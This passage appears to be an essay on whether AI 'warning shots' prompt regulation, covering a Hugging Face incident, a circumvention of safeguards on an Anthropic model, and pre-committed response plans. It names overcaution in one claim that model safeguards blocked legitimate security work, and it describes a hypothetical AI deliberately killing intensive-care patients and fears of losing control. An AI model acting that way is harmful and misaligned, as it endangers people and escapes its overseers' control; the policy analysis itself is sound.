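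In early June, Trump ordered the government to set up a process for evaluating such abilities and invited companies to submit models voluntarily before release. That week, the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. It lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened those safeguards. Officials also asked OpenAI to hold back the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face incident.

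Seeing what AI could do was therefore enough to produce some restraint before the incident. In an essay, Amodei argues that Mythos made the risks undeniable. But most of these measures were voluntary or short-lived, and the order could not be used to create mandatory licences. The incident did not quickly lead to a binding national system either. In late November, Amodei was still describing what a law on testing and blocking dangerous models should contain.

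People may respond slowly to an event because they don't agree on what it means. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, imagines an AI system that deliberately kills thousands of intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has lost interest. Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a warning shot works only if people already know what such an event would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next.

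A comment on her essay quotes the writer Gwern saying that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact". After a near miss, one person concludes that disaster was close, while another concludes that the safeguards worked. If companies patch each problem and nothing terrible follows, people may get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them.

Reactions to the Hugging Face incident partly support this. Some experts saw it as evidence that developers could lose control of AI. The chief executive of Hugging Face argued that defenders needed open models with fewer restrictions, because the safeguards on other models had blocked legitimate security work. Another expert expected governments to restrict open models instead. Others called for better passwords or stronger controls outside the models. These responses can be compatible, but they don't form a single demand that a government could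 easily meet.

The Covid-19 pandemic is a more troubling precedent. *Will there be warning shots*, a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that biosecurity experts had long worried about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Scientists could not agree whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but one might have expected the possibility alone to lead to a ban on the riskiest work. As of August 2025, such research continued largely without limits worldwide, though the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. The supplement also warns that an AI disaster could strengthen the case for more AI, for example to defend against a pandemic that a terrorist created with AI's help.

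Elmore's account is hard to test because she can say that people were prepared for an event if it leads to action, and unprepared if it doesn't. A fair test would measure people's beliefs before an incident and then compare how prepared and unprepared people responded. The companies that paused in 2026 fit her view, since many of their employees already understood the danger, but these companies also controlled the models and had the most direct reason to act.

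Others believe governments can act without a disaster because the main obstacle is a lack of attention. They expect politicians to take AI seriously once they understand that it could threaten their own lives and power. The effects of Mythos support this, as does the release of ChatGPT, which drew regulators' attention to risks that Amodei had worried about for years. The ozone treaties also show that governments can limit a profitable product before most people feel any harm. But attention can fade, and governments may respond with measures that require little sacrifice.

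Mengesha proposes settling part of the disagreement in advance by having companies, governments and operators of vital infrastructure file plans that state what they would do in particular scenarios and what would trigger each step. The plans would make it harder for them to decide after an incident that it did not count. Each would also know how the others intended to respond, which matters if developers tend to copy their rivals. Companies have a reason to resist, because a fixed trigger would take away their freedom to carry on when competition made stopping most expensive.
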